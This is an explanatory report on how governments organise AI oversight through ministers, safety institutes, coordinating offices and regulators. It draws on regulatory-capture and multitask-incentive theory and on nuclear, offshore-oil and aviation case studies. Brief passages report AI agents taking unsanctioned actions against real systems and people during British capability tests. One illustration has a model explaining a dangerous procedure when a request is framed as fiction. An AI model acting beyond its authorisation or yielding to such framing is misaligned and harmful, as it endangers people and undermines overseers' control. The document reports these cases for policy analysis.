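# AI ministries, safety institutes and regulators, and whether institutional form affects safety

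## The four kinds of government AI body and what counts as a safety outcome

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through four kinds of public body. Some make policy, some test AI models, some coordinate other agencies, and some enforce laws that predate AI. They differ in institutional form, which means their mandate, legal powers, legal basis, reporting line, budget and staff. It is hard to tell whether form affects safety, partly because safer outcomes are hard to observe.

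An AI minister is a member of a government whose portfolio has AI in its name, whether or not they head a ministry. Kanishka Narayan became one of the more senior AI ministers in July 2026, when Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked him to attend cabinet as minister for AI, according to The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026).

A safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and usually has no power to compel or forbid anything. Britain's was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests the most capable models from the leading companies, some before release.

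A coordinating office, often near the head of government, directs or aligns the AI work of several agencies. In October 2026, President Trump announced one called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

A sectoral regulator oversees one field, such as medicines, finance or road vehicles, and applies its existing powers to AI in that field. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, uses the same laws to review pacemakers and AI software that reads medical scans.

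*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the public bodies that help govern general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no leading developer. Four in five of these bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, so oversight there is mostly done by bodies that were not designed for it. Newspapers give a skewed picture because they cover ministers and institutes far more than these older authorities.

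### From 2017 to 2026

The United Arab Emirates named the world's first AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, in 2017, according to *यी हुन् एआई मन्त्री बनाउने देश* (2026), a survey of such posts by the Nepali newspaper Kantipur. His strategy aims to make the country a world leader in AI, and he has required every ministry to appoint a chief AI officer. So the best-known early example of the post was largely about promoting AI. The survey also covers Canada, Kazakhstan and Albania.

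Safety institutes came six years later, in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced one. Five other jurisdictions followed with institutes or similar bodies. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank policy brief, groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which does place legal duties on companies that build general-purpose models.

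Britain and the United States then renamed their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one dropped "safety" from its name a few months later. In July 2026 Burnham gave AI a seat in cabinet. In the same reshuffle he abolished the science and technology department, which had run AI policy, and folded it into a new business and trade department. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era. The Super Intelligence Force followed within a week.

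### Why the name is a poor guide

Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the September order made "superintelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications. The word ordinarily means AI far beyond human ability. As a result of the order, the American testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, has its third name in three years. Its evaluation work continues, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system.

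The centre's mandate is a better guide to its role than its title. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is meant to evaluate cyber, biological and chemical risks. It is also meant to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

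In Britain, the institute's one-word name change came with a change in its mandate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, counts two shifts in that mandate in fifteen months, from AI safety broadly to national security. Narayan's promotion gave him a grander title, but his brief no longer includes online safety, and The Next Web noted at the time that it was unclear what budget or authority came with the seat.

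An observer learns more from seven features. The first is the body's mandate, including which duty prevails when two conflict. The second is whether it has the legal power to demand documents, impose fines or stop a release. Few of the testing bodies have any of these powers. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample the power to act on their findings.

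A government AI body is harder to undo if it has statutory footing, meaning a basis in legislation. Without it, a minister can abolish the body or redirect its work. The reporting line determines who can overrule the staff and who hears bad news first. According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, the director of national intelligence leads the American Super Intelligence Force, and its members include the vice president and Treasury secretary, which puts it very close to the president. Some safety institutes sit inside government departments and others are independent of government, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025).

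Budget and staff matter because AI companies compete for the same engineers. The last feature, access to models, is peculiar to this field. An inspector can buy a household appliance and take it apart, but an unreleased model stays on its developer's computers, and an evaluator can examine only what the developer or the law allows. The British institute's access depends on the companies' cooperation, and the American centre also works through voluntary agreements.

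### Stix's framework

*Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) made an early attempt to organize such features, two years before the first safety institutes. It classifies future AI institutions by purpose, geography (their members and the reach of their jurisdiction) and capacity (their technical infrastructure and people).

Most of the detail is under purpose, where Stix describes four roles. A coordinator aligns the efforts of others and has no agenda of its own. An analyser gathers evidence and identifies gaps. A developer drafts policies to fill those gaps (elsewhere in AI policy, the word means a company that builds models). An investigator checks whether companies or governments follow the rules. An institution may combine several roles, and Stix sees some merit in that, since whoever wrote a rule has a good idea of what compliance looks like.

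The Super Intelligence Force fits the coordinator role fairly well. The British institute resembles an investigator, but it relies on the goodwill of those it investigates, and Stix distinguishes sharply between that arrangement and a legal right to internal documents. An AI minister comes closest to the policy-drafting role but fits it poorly, because Stix wanted that role to outlast election cycles and no minister is guaranteed to do so.

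The capacity axis has held up best over time. A government that cannot run its own tests has to ask companies what is technically possible. Their answers then shape the rules, even when the companies are honest.

Stix deliberately excludes institutions that enforce the law and existing institutions that governments adapt to AI. This leaves out sectoral regulators, which is a large gap given how much of the work older bodies do. Stix also says little about institutions that must both promote and monitor the AI industry. The paper's main reason for urgency is that institutions are difficult to change once they exist, but this looks doubtful after the British institute's mandate shifted twice in fifteen months. The claim may still hold for bodies with a statutory basis, which is a reason to treat that basis as a separate feature.

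### Two varieties of capture

Capture is a consistent shift in a public body's decisions away from its public purpose and towards another interest, usually that of the industry it regulates. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulatory capture as consistently or repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

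Requiring intent makes capture hard to prove. A rule that benefits a company is weak evidence, since officials can make mistakes and a rule that serves the public can also serve a company. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to give a falsifiable account of the public interest, to show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and to show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They think most allegations fail this test. In one of their examples, a letter from 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission could be made useful to the railroads. The letter shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

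The same caution applies to AI, where meetings and planned consultations do not show a policy moving in anyone's favour. CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump announced the force a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. One would expect that sequence if the president had simply consulted the people who know most, though it might make a reader suspicious. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations among those the force will approach.

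Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public still gains on balance, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. A safety institute that softens a report to keep its access to models would probably be only weakly captured, and still worth having.

The other variety does not require lobbying. A government has its own goal of promoting AI, through more investment, wider adoption and a lead over rival countries. A minister who has promised growth may withhold an awkward test result, or staff may learn which findings are unwelcome and stop looking for them. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because neither the intent nor the action comes from the industry. They do allow that other interests, such as labour unions, can capture a regulator.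 A government's economic policy is a harder case, since an elected government has a fair claim to decide what the public interest is. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president openly praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

A benchmark for the public interest is therefore necessary. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests deriving it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well for a food and drug regulator but badly for a body with no statute of its own. It is also awkward to apply to a body with a dual mandate to promote an industry and control its risks. Officials at the American testing centre who argue against a foreign safety rule are carrying out their mandate. Safety may suffer as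 much as it would under capture, but the cause is the mandate, so better-behaved officials would not fix the problem.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Limits on lobbying, or on officials leaving for jobs in the industry, address capture by companies but not pressure from a minister who wants good news. The plausible remedies for that pressure are a separate reporting line, a basis in statute, or a right to publish findings without permission.

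### From form to harm avoided

If form affects safety, it does so in several steps. Form shapes the expertise a body can hire and keep. That expertise, together with access, produces information about risk. Someone then makes a decision based on that information, the decision changes a developer's conduct, and the change prevents harm. For example, a testing body with the budget to hire biologists might discover that a model will explain a dangerous procedure if a user phrases the request as fiction. The body could tell the developer, which could fix the safeguard before release, so that a person who would have exploited the gap never finds it.

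A failure at any link can break the chain. Biologists can't learn anything without access, and a finding doesn't protect anyone if the minister who receives it doesn't act on it. The same feature can also strengthen one link and weaken another. IAPS notes that the early institutes' closeness to industry has been productive but might affect their impartiality. In terms of the chain, closeness helps with information but may make the decision worse. Legal powers could do the reverse, improving the decision but reducing the information if companies threatened with fines volunteer less.

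The last link, harm avoided, matters most, but researchers can rarely measure it, particularly when the harm is a rare disaster. Suppose a body cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Halving the risk would be an enormous achievement, but it would raise the chance of ten years without a catastrophe only from about 82% to about 90%. A decade without one is therefore almost no evidence that the body worked.

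Harms that are more common produce more data, but the data are hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Schwab and colleagues cite these figures but warn that such monitors give an incomplete picture. The 55% rise could reflect worse systems, more users or more willingness to report incidents. A regulator that requires companies to report their incidents will also raise the count, though it may be doing its job well.

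Comparing countries does not help much either. Developers sell much the same model everywhere, so fixing a flaw that British testers catch also protects users in Brazil. The benefit would not show up as a difference between the two countries.

What remains is intermediate outcomes: steps towards safety that an observer can see, as distinct from harm avoided.

| Link in the chain | What an observer can record | How it can mislead |
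| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Specialists hired and kept | They may have no access to the models that matter |
| Information about risk | A flaw or dangerous capability found | More testing yields more findings, whatever the level of risk |
| Decision | A warning, an order, a fine | The developer may ignore it or absorb the cost |
| Developer's conduct | A flaw fixed, a release delayed, a rule obeyed | The developer might have done the same unprompted |

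Evidence from the lower rows is worth more because it leaves fewer causal links to assume. In July 2026 the British institute published an account of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its own capability tests. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The count is evidence about risk, but it does not by itself show whether any developer changed anything. Stronger evidence would be a dated report from the testers of a flaw that the developer did not know about, followed soon afterwards by a repair.

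Even good intermediate outcomes can make for unfair comparisons. Safety institutes cannot issue fines, so counting fines would score them all at zero. There would also be few fines to count almost anywhere, because only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the European Union legally requires a developer to have its model evaluated. Counting the flaws each body finds would favor the institutes and undervalue coordinating offices, which should be judged by whether a finding in one agency led to action in another.

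## How promoting an industry affects the job of keeping it safe

AI bodies are too young to show whether a duty to promote the industry weakens the work of keeping it safe. Nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation have longer records. In each, a government at some point gave both jobs to one agency or ministry, and critics later blamed a disaster on the combination. Economists have a version of this argument in which safety suffers even when every official is honest. Critics usually call the problem a conflict of interest, which makes it sound like a problem of character.

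### Why the goal that is harder to measure loses

The standard model, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), covers any employer who gives a worker several tasks and can measure some better than others. One of their examples is a schoolteacher whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teacher to spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity, writing and speech. A stronger reward brings more work when a job has only one task, but when it has two, the reward also moves work from one to the other.

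The worker in the model divides attention among tasks, and each extra unit of attention is more tiring than the last. The employer sees only a noisy measure of the result of each task, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus on each measure. If the worker cares only about total attention, every task that gets any of it must satisfy

$$\alpha_k\,\mu_k'(t_k) = C'(t_1 + t_2 + \dots)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the bonus on task $k$, $\mu_k'(t_k)$ is how much one more unit of attention raises the measured result, and $C'$ is the cost of that unit to the worker. The worker therefore divides attention so that one more unit earns the same amount on every task that gets any, and gives none to a task where it would earn less than $C'$.

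One remedy is a bigger bonus on the badly measured task, but it makes the worker's pay depend more on luck. A cautious worker wants compensation of $\tfrac{1}{2}r\alpha_k^2\sigma_k^2$ for that risk, where $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, $\alpha_k$ is the bonus rate on the task, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the measurement error. For a safety regulator that variance can be very large, because disasters are so rare that a bonus for years without one would mostly reward luck.

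Suppose an official has 10 units of effort to divide between promoting an industry and making it safe. Society gains 3 from each unit spent on promotion and 5 from each unit spent on safety. The official's superiors see all of the gain from promotion, such as new factories and jobs, but only a fifth of the gain from safety, because most of it is accidents that never happened. If they reward what they see, a unit of promotion earns the official 3 and a unit of safety earns 1. The official then spends all 10 units on promotion, and society gains 30 instead of the 50 it could have had.

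The superiors here may sincerely believe that safety comes first, but saying so in a speech does not change the reward for promoting the industry or for keeping it safe. Better measurement would shift effort toward safety only if superiors could see more than 60% of the safety gain, so an improvement from 20% to 50% would have no effect. This all-or-nothing result comes from the simple arithmetic. In a real agency, the first inspector does more good than the hundredth, so neglect is a matter of degree.

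Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to weaken the reward for the task that is easy to measure, even to the point of paying a flat salary. This is hard to do in a government that wants to promote an industry, because much of the reward isn't money. For example, a minister who opens a data centre gets credit for it regardless of civil service pay.

*The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) extends the model to civil servants, who rarely earn large bonuses, by replacing bonuses with reputation. Officials work partly because good results persuade future employers that they are able. When an agency pursues several missions, outsiders find it harder to tell ability from chance, so effort does less for officials' reputations and they put in less of it. The problem is worse when missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which ones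 the agency is pursuing.

The two models make different predictions that can be tested against data. If effort simply shifts towards promotion, the measurable goal, then promotion should do well while safety suffers. If having several missions weakens the motive to work at all, both should suffer.

### What separation changes and what it costs

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how an employer should divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. They conclude that each task should be one person's responsibility, and that one worker should get the hard-to-measure tasks and the other the easy-to-measure ones. The employer can then reward measurable work strongly without drawing effort away from work that is hard to measure. Applied to government, this is an argument for taking the job of promoting an industry away from its safety regulator.

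The numbers from the example show how much a split might gain and how easily a government could lose it.

| Arrangement | Effort on promotion | Effort on safety | Gain to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One body, rewarded for what superiors see | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Two bodies with equal budgets | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| The same, but each loses a quarter of its effort to coordination | 3.75 | 3.75 | 30 |
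| Equal budgets, but the government acts on only 60% of the safety work | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Two bodies, with a fifth of the budget for safety | 8 | 2 | 34 |

Coordination between separate agencies is difficult when promotion and safety draw on the same knowledge. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a dissertation on American regulators that also have other duties, distinguishes an agency's goals from the tasks that serve them. Two goals may conflict even though the tasks depend on each other. When Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve in 2010, the Fed's defenders argued that contact with banks supplied data for setting monetary policy. Congress left supervision with the Fed and created a vice chairman to give supervision more standing.

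A separate safety body may also have little political support. Companies, and often unions and local politicians, back the promotion body, while the safety body mainly helps people who don't know they would otherwise have had an accident. The superiors who saw only a fifth of the safety gain still write the budget. Separation takes the choice away from the official, but a legislature can make the same mistake when it divides the money.

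It also leaves the safety staff with weak rewards. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, the worker whose tasks are hard to measure gets lower bonuses and less strenuous work, so something other than visible results has to motivate a safety inspector. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole suggest that professionalization might help, because it gives an agency a sense of mission and specialized officials have stronger incentives. For example, an engineer who cares what other engineers think may work hard on a risk that no minister will notice.

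The formal argument for splitting an agency rests on a model that Holmstrom and Milgrom admit "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". The model lets the employer group tasks at will and leaves out complementary tasks, where doing one makes another easier. Complementary tasks are the main reason not to split an agency, so the model can't show whether the gains from splitting exceed the costs.

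### Capture by the industry

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally get the regulation they want. Regulation can benefit them by keeping out competitors, and a few firms with a lot at stake organize more easily than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. On this view, a regulator's duty to promote the industry hardly matters, because the regulator will end up serving the industry whatever its mandate.

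Carpenter and Moss think this is too fatalistic. They object especially to Stigler's advice to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. One of their examples is the American limits on cotton dust in the workplace. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes once they complied, and he presumed that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, broad public support or the general difficulty of changing American policy could also keep a rule in place.

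A duty to promote an industry probably makes regulatory capture easier, because officials meet companies as partners and share some of their aims. It also makes capture harder to detect, since an official who makes a lenient decision may be carrying out the duty to promote the industry.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, give another reason to divide authority. They assume that regulators are self-interested and might make a private deal with the firm. The intuition is roughly that a lone regulator who knows everything about a firm could charge it a lot for staying silent, so the government must pay the regulator at least as much to report honestly. If several regulators each watch part of the firm, each has less discretion to abuse, and the government can pay less to keep them honest. The result holds for side deals that the firm would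 accept whatever its private circumstances.

Laffont and Martimort's result supports having more than one regulator. It offers little support for moving promotion elsewhere, which would still leave a single regulator to capture. The reforms that followed the disasters below mostly separated functions and gave each one to a single body, so the result gives them only limited support.

### Nuclear power in the United States and Japan

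The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage nuclear power and make it safe. During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly charged that its rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving responsibility for safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and responsibility for expanding nuclear power to the Energy Research and Development Administration.

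No accident at a commercial reactor had killed members of the public before Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, so the case is poor evidence that combining promotion and regulation in one agency caused disasters. It is better evidence of how well separating them works. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, a year after the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed it to operate. The presidential inquiry into the accident found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator. That isn't surprising, since the new commission had inherited the old one's regulatory staff, whose habits Congress could not change as quickly as their mandate.

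In Japan, the nuclear safety regulator had a conflict of interest because it reported to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. An inquiry commissioned by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that NISA and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA had not ordered the company to fix the problem.

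This is unusually good evidence because it shows at which step expertise failed to produce safety. NISA had the information but did not act on it. The multitask model predicts roughly this, because an order would have imposed an immediate cost on a company that the ministry supported, and nobody would have seen the benefit unless the wave came.

But Japan also had a second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised from the prime minister's Cabinet Office, outside the industry ministry. It did not get the problem fixed either. Critics of NISA's place in that ministry often leave out the commission, though its failure suggests that a separate body without much power adds little.

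The government announced in August 2011 that it would merge the two bodies and place the result under the environment ministry. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, is an independent commission with the power to keep reactors shut. In November 2024 it blocked a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. NISA would probably not have done that, though Japanese opinion about nuclear power had also changed a great deal by then.

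### The Minerals Management Service

The most familiar American example is the Minerals Management Service, which Interior Secretary James Watt created in 1982. It collected the government's oil and gas revenue, leased the seabed to drillers and regulated their safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased to BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the agency, citing its "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

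The department's inspector general found that the agency's revenue staff had accepted meals, trips and golf outings from oil companies, and that staff at a Louisiana office overseeing drilling had accepted similar gifts. One employee there said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. Those ties might well make inspections lenient, but they come from the local labour market, and a separate safety agency would hire in the same towns.

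Carrigan doubts that revenue collection had much to do with the spill. The revenue and offshore divisions worked in different places, with different skills and poorly connected computer systems. Critics had noticed that the agency could fund itself partly from rent on its leases. That rent came only from leases that were not yet producing, and Congress fixed the amount in advance. If this money influenced officials at all, it should have made them slower to issue permits, even though it looks like a motive to be lenient with drillers.

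Leasing and safety were much closer together, because a single division handled both. Watt combined them because the two agencies that shared the offshore work before 1982 had duplicated some tasks and overlooked others. Their poor coordination had also made it harder to stop companies from taking oil without reporting it.

Carrigan accepts that the combined division made it possible for leasing to crowd out safety, but argues that politicians decided which goal took priority. From the mid-1990s Congress held no hearings on the agency's regulatory work and gave most of the offshore budget increases to leasing and the assessment of new fields. A 2006 law required the agency to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. A regulator responsible only for safety would have faced the same Congress, at a time when polls were also moving towards favouring production.

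The budget history closely resembles the last row of the table above. For years Congress kept finding mistakes in the revenue division, and it raised that division's funding at the expense of the offshore division, about which it heard few complaints. Offshore spills were at historically low levels until 2010. As Carrigan points out, this was weak evidence of safety, but legislators had little other evidence.

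Carrigan is persuasive up to a point, but takes the politicians' preferences as given, even though they depended partly on what the regulator told them. Some of the agency's scientists complained that leasing decisions gave their warnings too little weight. Shortly before the explosion, President Obama said oil rigs today "generally don't cause spills". An independent safety agency might not have changed his mind, but it would have had less reason to keep quiet about the risks.

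Splitting the agency also brought back some of the problems that Watt had tried to solve. Salazar's plan for the breakup called for "close program coordination" between the new leasing and safety bodies. Carrigan expected the old disputes between agencies to return.

### Aviation after 1996

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a legislature removes an agency's duty to promote an industry and leaves the rest of the agency unchanged. From 1958 the FAA had to promote civil aviation as well as make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics blamed the dual mandate for the agency's leniency towards a fast-growing airline. That autumn Congress removed the duty to promote civil aviation, although the law still directs the agency to encourage its development.

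In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft later crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a new flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made the program more powerful during development, and FAA officials involved in the certification did not fully understand the change.

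The FAA's dependence on Boeing is a better explanation than its old promotion duty, which had been gone for two decades. The pressures in the multitask model were all still present. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement Congress had encouraged partly because the agency lacked the staff to check everything itself. Delay was also visibly costly, because Boeing was losing orders to its European rival Airbus.

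Beyond that one aircraft, however, US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major crash, which is hard to reconcile with a thoroughly captured regulator. The 1996 reform can't explain much of this, because flying had been getting safer for decades before it. At most, the case supports the fairly narrow conclusion that deleting a promotion duty does not protect a regulator that relies on the industry for its expertise.

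### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Four agencies remembered mainly for their failures are a bad sample. To get a better one, Carrigan used scores from the George W. Bush administration. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office rated almost every federal programme from 0 to 100 for achieving its goals. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's scores, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

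| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and something else | 38 | 47.9 |

The combined agencies scored about nine points lower than the other agencies as a group, a gap that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department and allowed for differences in funding. The combined agencies scored 24% lower than the pure regulators and 15% lower than the agencies that did not regulate. A Cato Institute review of the later book gives 32% and 17%, but those figures are how much higher the other two groups scored than the combined agencies.

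The combined agencies' regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, so both did badly. If officials had been sacrificing regulation to the other mission, the other programmes should have scored well. The scores better fit Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole's account, in which having several missions weakens the incentive to pursue any of them. They fit poorly with the multitask model and with the usual story about MMS and NISA.

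Confusion about goals seems to explain little of the gap in performance. In a government survey of federal employees, 29% of those in the combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities, compared with about 32% elsewhere. When Carrigan took this into account, the gap shrank by 14%. Carrigan suspects that poor coordination accounts for some of the rest, because separating staff within an agency to keep its goals from conflicting makes it harder for them to work together.

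These scores warrant caution for several reasons. They record whether a programme met its stated goals, so a regulator with modest goals could score well, and they don't measure disasters avoided. The budget office also favoured agencies with a conservative reputation. The difference in reputation between the Labor and Interior departments was worth about 11 points, which is more than the gap Carrigan was trying to explain, though it does not account for that gap. "Something else" also covers grants, loans and research as well as promotion.

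Splitting a combined agency would not necessarily close the nine-point gap in scores. Governments may combine functions where the work is intertwined and difficult, and two agencies would struggle with that work too. This can't be tested with the data, which don't record when a programme moved from one agency to another. Carrigan can therefore find that combined agencies perform worse and still argue that combining functions is sometimes the better choice.

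*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) finds that agencies with more programmes do worse largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. Staff in that position are less sure of their priorities. By this standard, a body that tests a company's AI models while helping the company sell them abroad has the kind of combined duties that Carrigan found most damaging, whereas testing models and funding university research is a fairly harmless combination.

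## AI ministers and ministries

Most AI ministers have to help AI companies grow and also answer for the harm those companies might do. Carrigan found that agencies do worse when they support and restrain the same firms, which suggests the post is a poor way to organize safety. But ministers also set agencies' purposes and budgets, and the argument for giving AI its own minister is mostly about those decisions.

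### What a cabinet seat provides

In a cabinet government, ministers settle the budget and the legislative programme among themselves. Departments want more money and more bills than the government has room for, so AI policy needs someone to argue for it when ministers decide what to drop. An AI minister can ask for money for testing, and can object when another department plans to use an unreliable model to decide benefit claims. The officials who run a testing institute can't do either, however good their evidence is.

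The post also gives parliament one person to question. When several departments share responsibility for AI, each can blame another for a failure. An AI minister has to explain what happened. Narayan did this in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to the British Parliament about AI agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended.

The seat doesn't come with technical staff or legal power over developers. A minister borrows experts from a department or an institute, and can propose laws but needs parliament to pass them. In October 2026 Narayan told companies not to release any system whose risks they could not adequately control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This was advice, and ignoring it would not in itself have broken the law.

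A prime minister can usually abolish an AI minister's post as easily as create it. A Canadian MP, quoted on the parliamentary proceedings site openparliament.ca, asked what the new AI minister was responsible for and how Canada could keep AI oversight stable when a cabinet change might remove that minister.

### The United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan

Al Olama works mostly to spread the use of AI in the United Arab Emirates. Kantipur describes a programme to train 100,000 programmers and encourage technology start-ups, in addition to the chief AI officers in each ministry. He is a minister of state, and since 2020 his title has also covered the digital economy and remote work. The chief AI officers extend the reach of his post, but they work in other ministers' departments.

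Those officers could be useful for safety. A ministry with an official who knows which AI systems it runs can switch off a faulty one much faster than a ministry that has to find out first. But the officers' job is to spread the technology, so they have little reason to look for its faults.

On 18 September 2025, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan signed a decree creating the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, ten days after announcing the plan, according to the Tajik news agency Asia-Plus. Its main mission is to use AI to modernize the economy. Tokayev formed it from the existing ministry for digital development, innovation and aerospace, moved the innovation work to the science ministry, and told the cabinet to redistribute the staff. The minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, has since pushed for fully digital public services and what would be Central Asia's largest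 supercomputing centre, Kantipur reports.

Tokayev wanted the ministry's head to rank as a deputy prime minister, above any of the other AI ministers discussed here, so Kazakhstan is a good place to check whether seniority protects safety. In November 2025 he signed an AI law that bans some manipulative systems and requires labels on AI-generated material. But members of parliament had started work on the bill before the ministry existed, so the law is weak evidence that the ministry improves safety. The ministry may still affect how well the law works.

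### Titles in Albania and India

Albania's Diella is software with a ministerial title. Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced it in 2025 to oversee public tenders and reduce corruption. Asia-Plus calls it the minister of public procurement, while the Indian magazine Outlook Business calls it the minister of state for AI. The first title describes the job better, since Diella oversees government purchasing, not AI companies.

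Diella also answers citizens' questions on a government website. The opposition called its appointment a "propaganda fantasy" and threatened to go to court, according to Kantipur. One of the main reasons to have a minister is that someone can lose their job over a bad decision. Software can't fill that role, so voters will have to blame Rama if Diella approves a corrupt tender.

Indian states disagree about whether to create an AI portfolio. Maharashtra approved a department of electronics, information technology and AI in April 2026. Kerala gave an AI portfolio to a cabinet minister, P.K. Kunhalikutty, on 20 May, and Tamil Nadu gave AI and digital services to R. Kumar a day later. Karnataka's IT minister, Priyank Kharge, rejected the idea and prefers a broad technology ministry, because the state would have to rename a narrower one if AI became redundant.

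The critics in Outlook Business's report care more about the ministers' budgets and expertise than their titles. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys, pointed out that states had appointed IT ministers before without giving any of them enough money to make a big impact. India has no national AI ministry, and its main federal money for AI, about 104 billion rupees, is in a national programme under the electronics and IT ministry. Umakant Soni, a co-founder of the company Bharat1.AI, worried that ministers who don't understand the technology could damage the industry they are trying to grow. Of the four business people the magazine quotes, only Kris Gopalakrishnan, an Infosys co-founder who supports the posts, mentioned regulation.

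### Canada

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former political journalist, minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation on 13 May 2025. According to BetaKit's *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios*, Carney created the post by splitting the old innovation and industry portfolio, and Solomon became responsible for a campaign promise of C$2.5 billion for broadband and data centres. Solomon also became minister for southern Ontario's regional development agency. In *Canada appoints first AI minister*, Lin interpreted the appointment as a sign that Canada wanted more use of AI for economic growth. Lin cites a Deloitte finding that 26% of Canadian organisations had adopted AI, compared with 34% worldwide.

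Matt Hatfield, who runs the digital rights group OpenMedia, welcomed the post for a different reason. He said in The Hill Times, an Ottawa newspaper, that it was good to put some space between AI and the industry department. But the Canada Gazette's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support* (2025), dated 3 July, makes the industry department responsible for supporting Solomon, so the two are less separate than his new title suggested. Canada seems to have an AI minister who relies on the industry ministry's officials, rather than the new AI ministry described in press reports.

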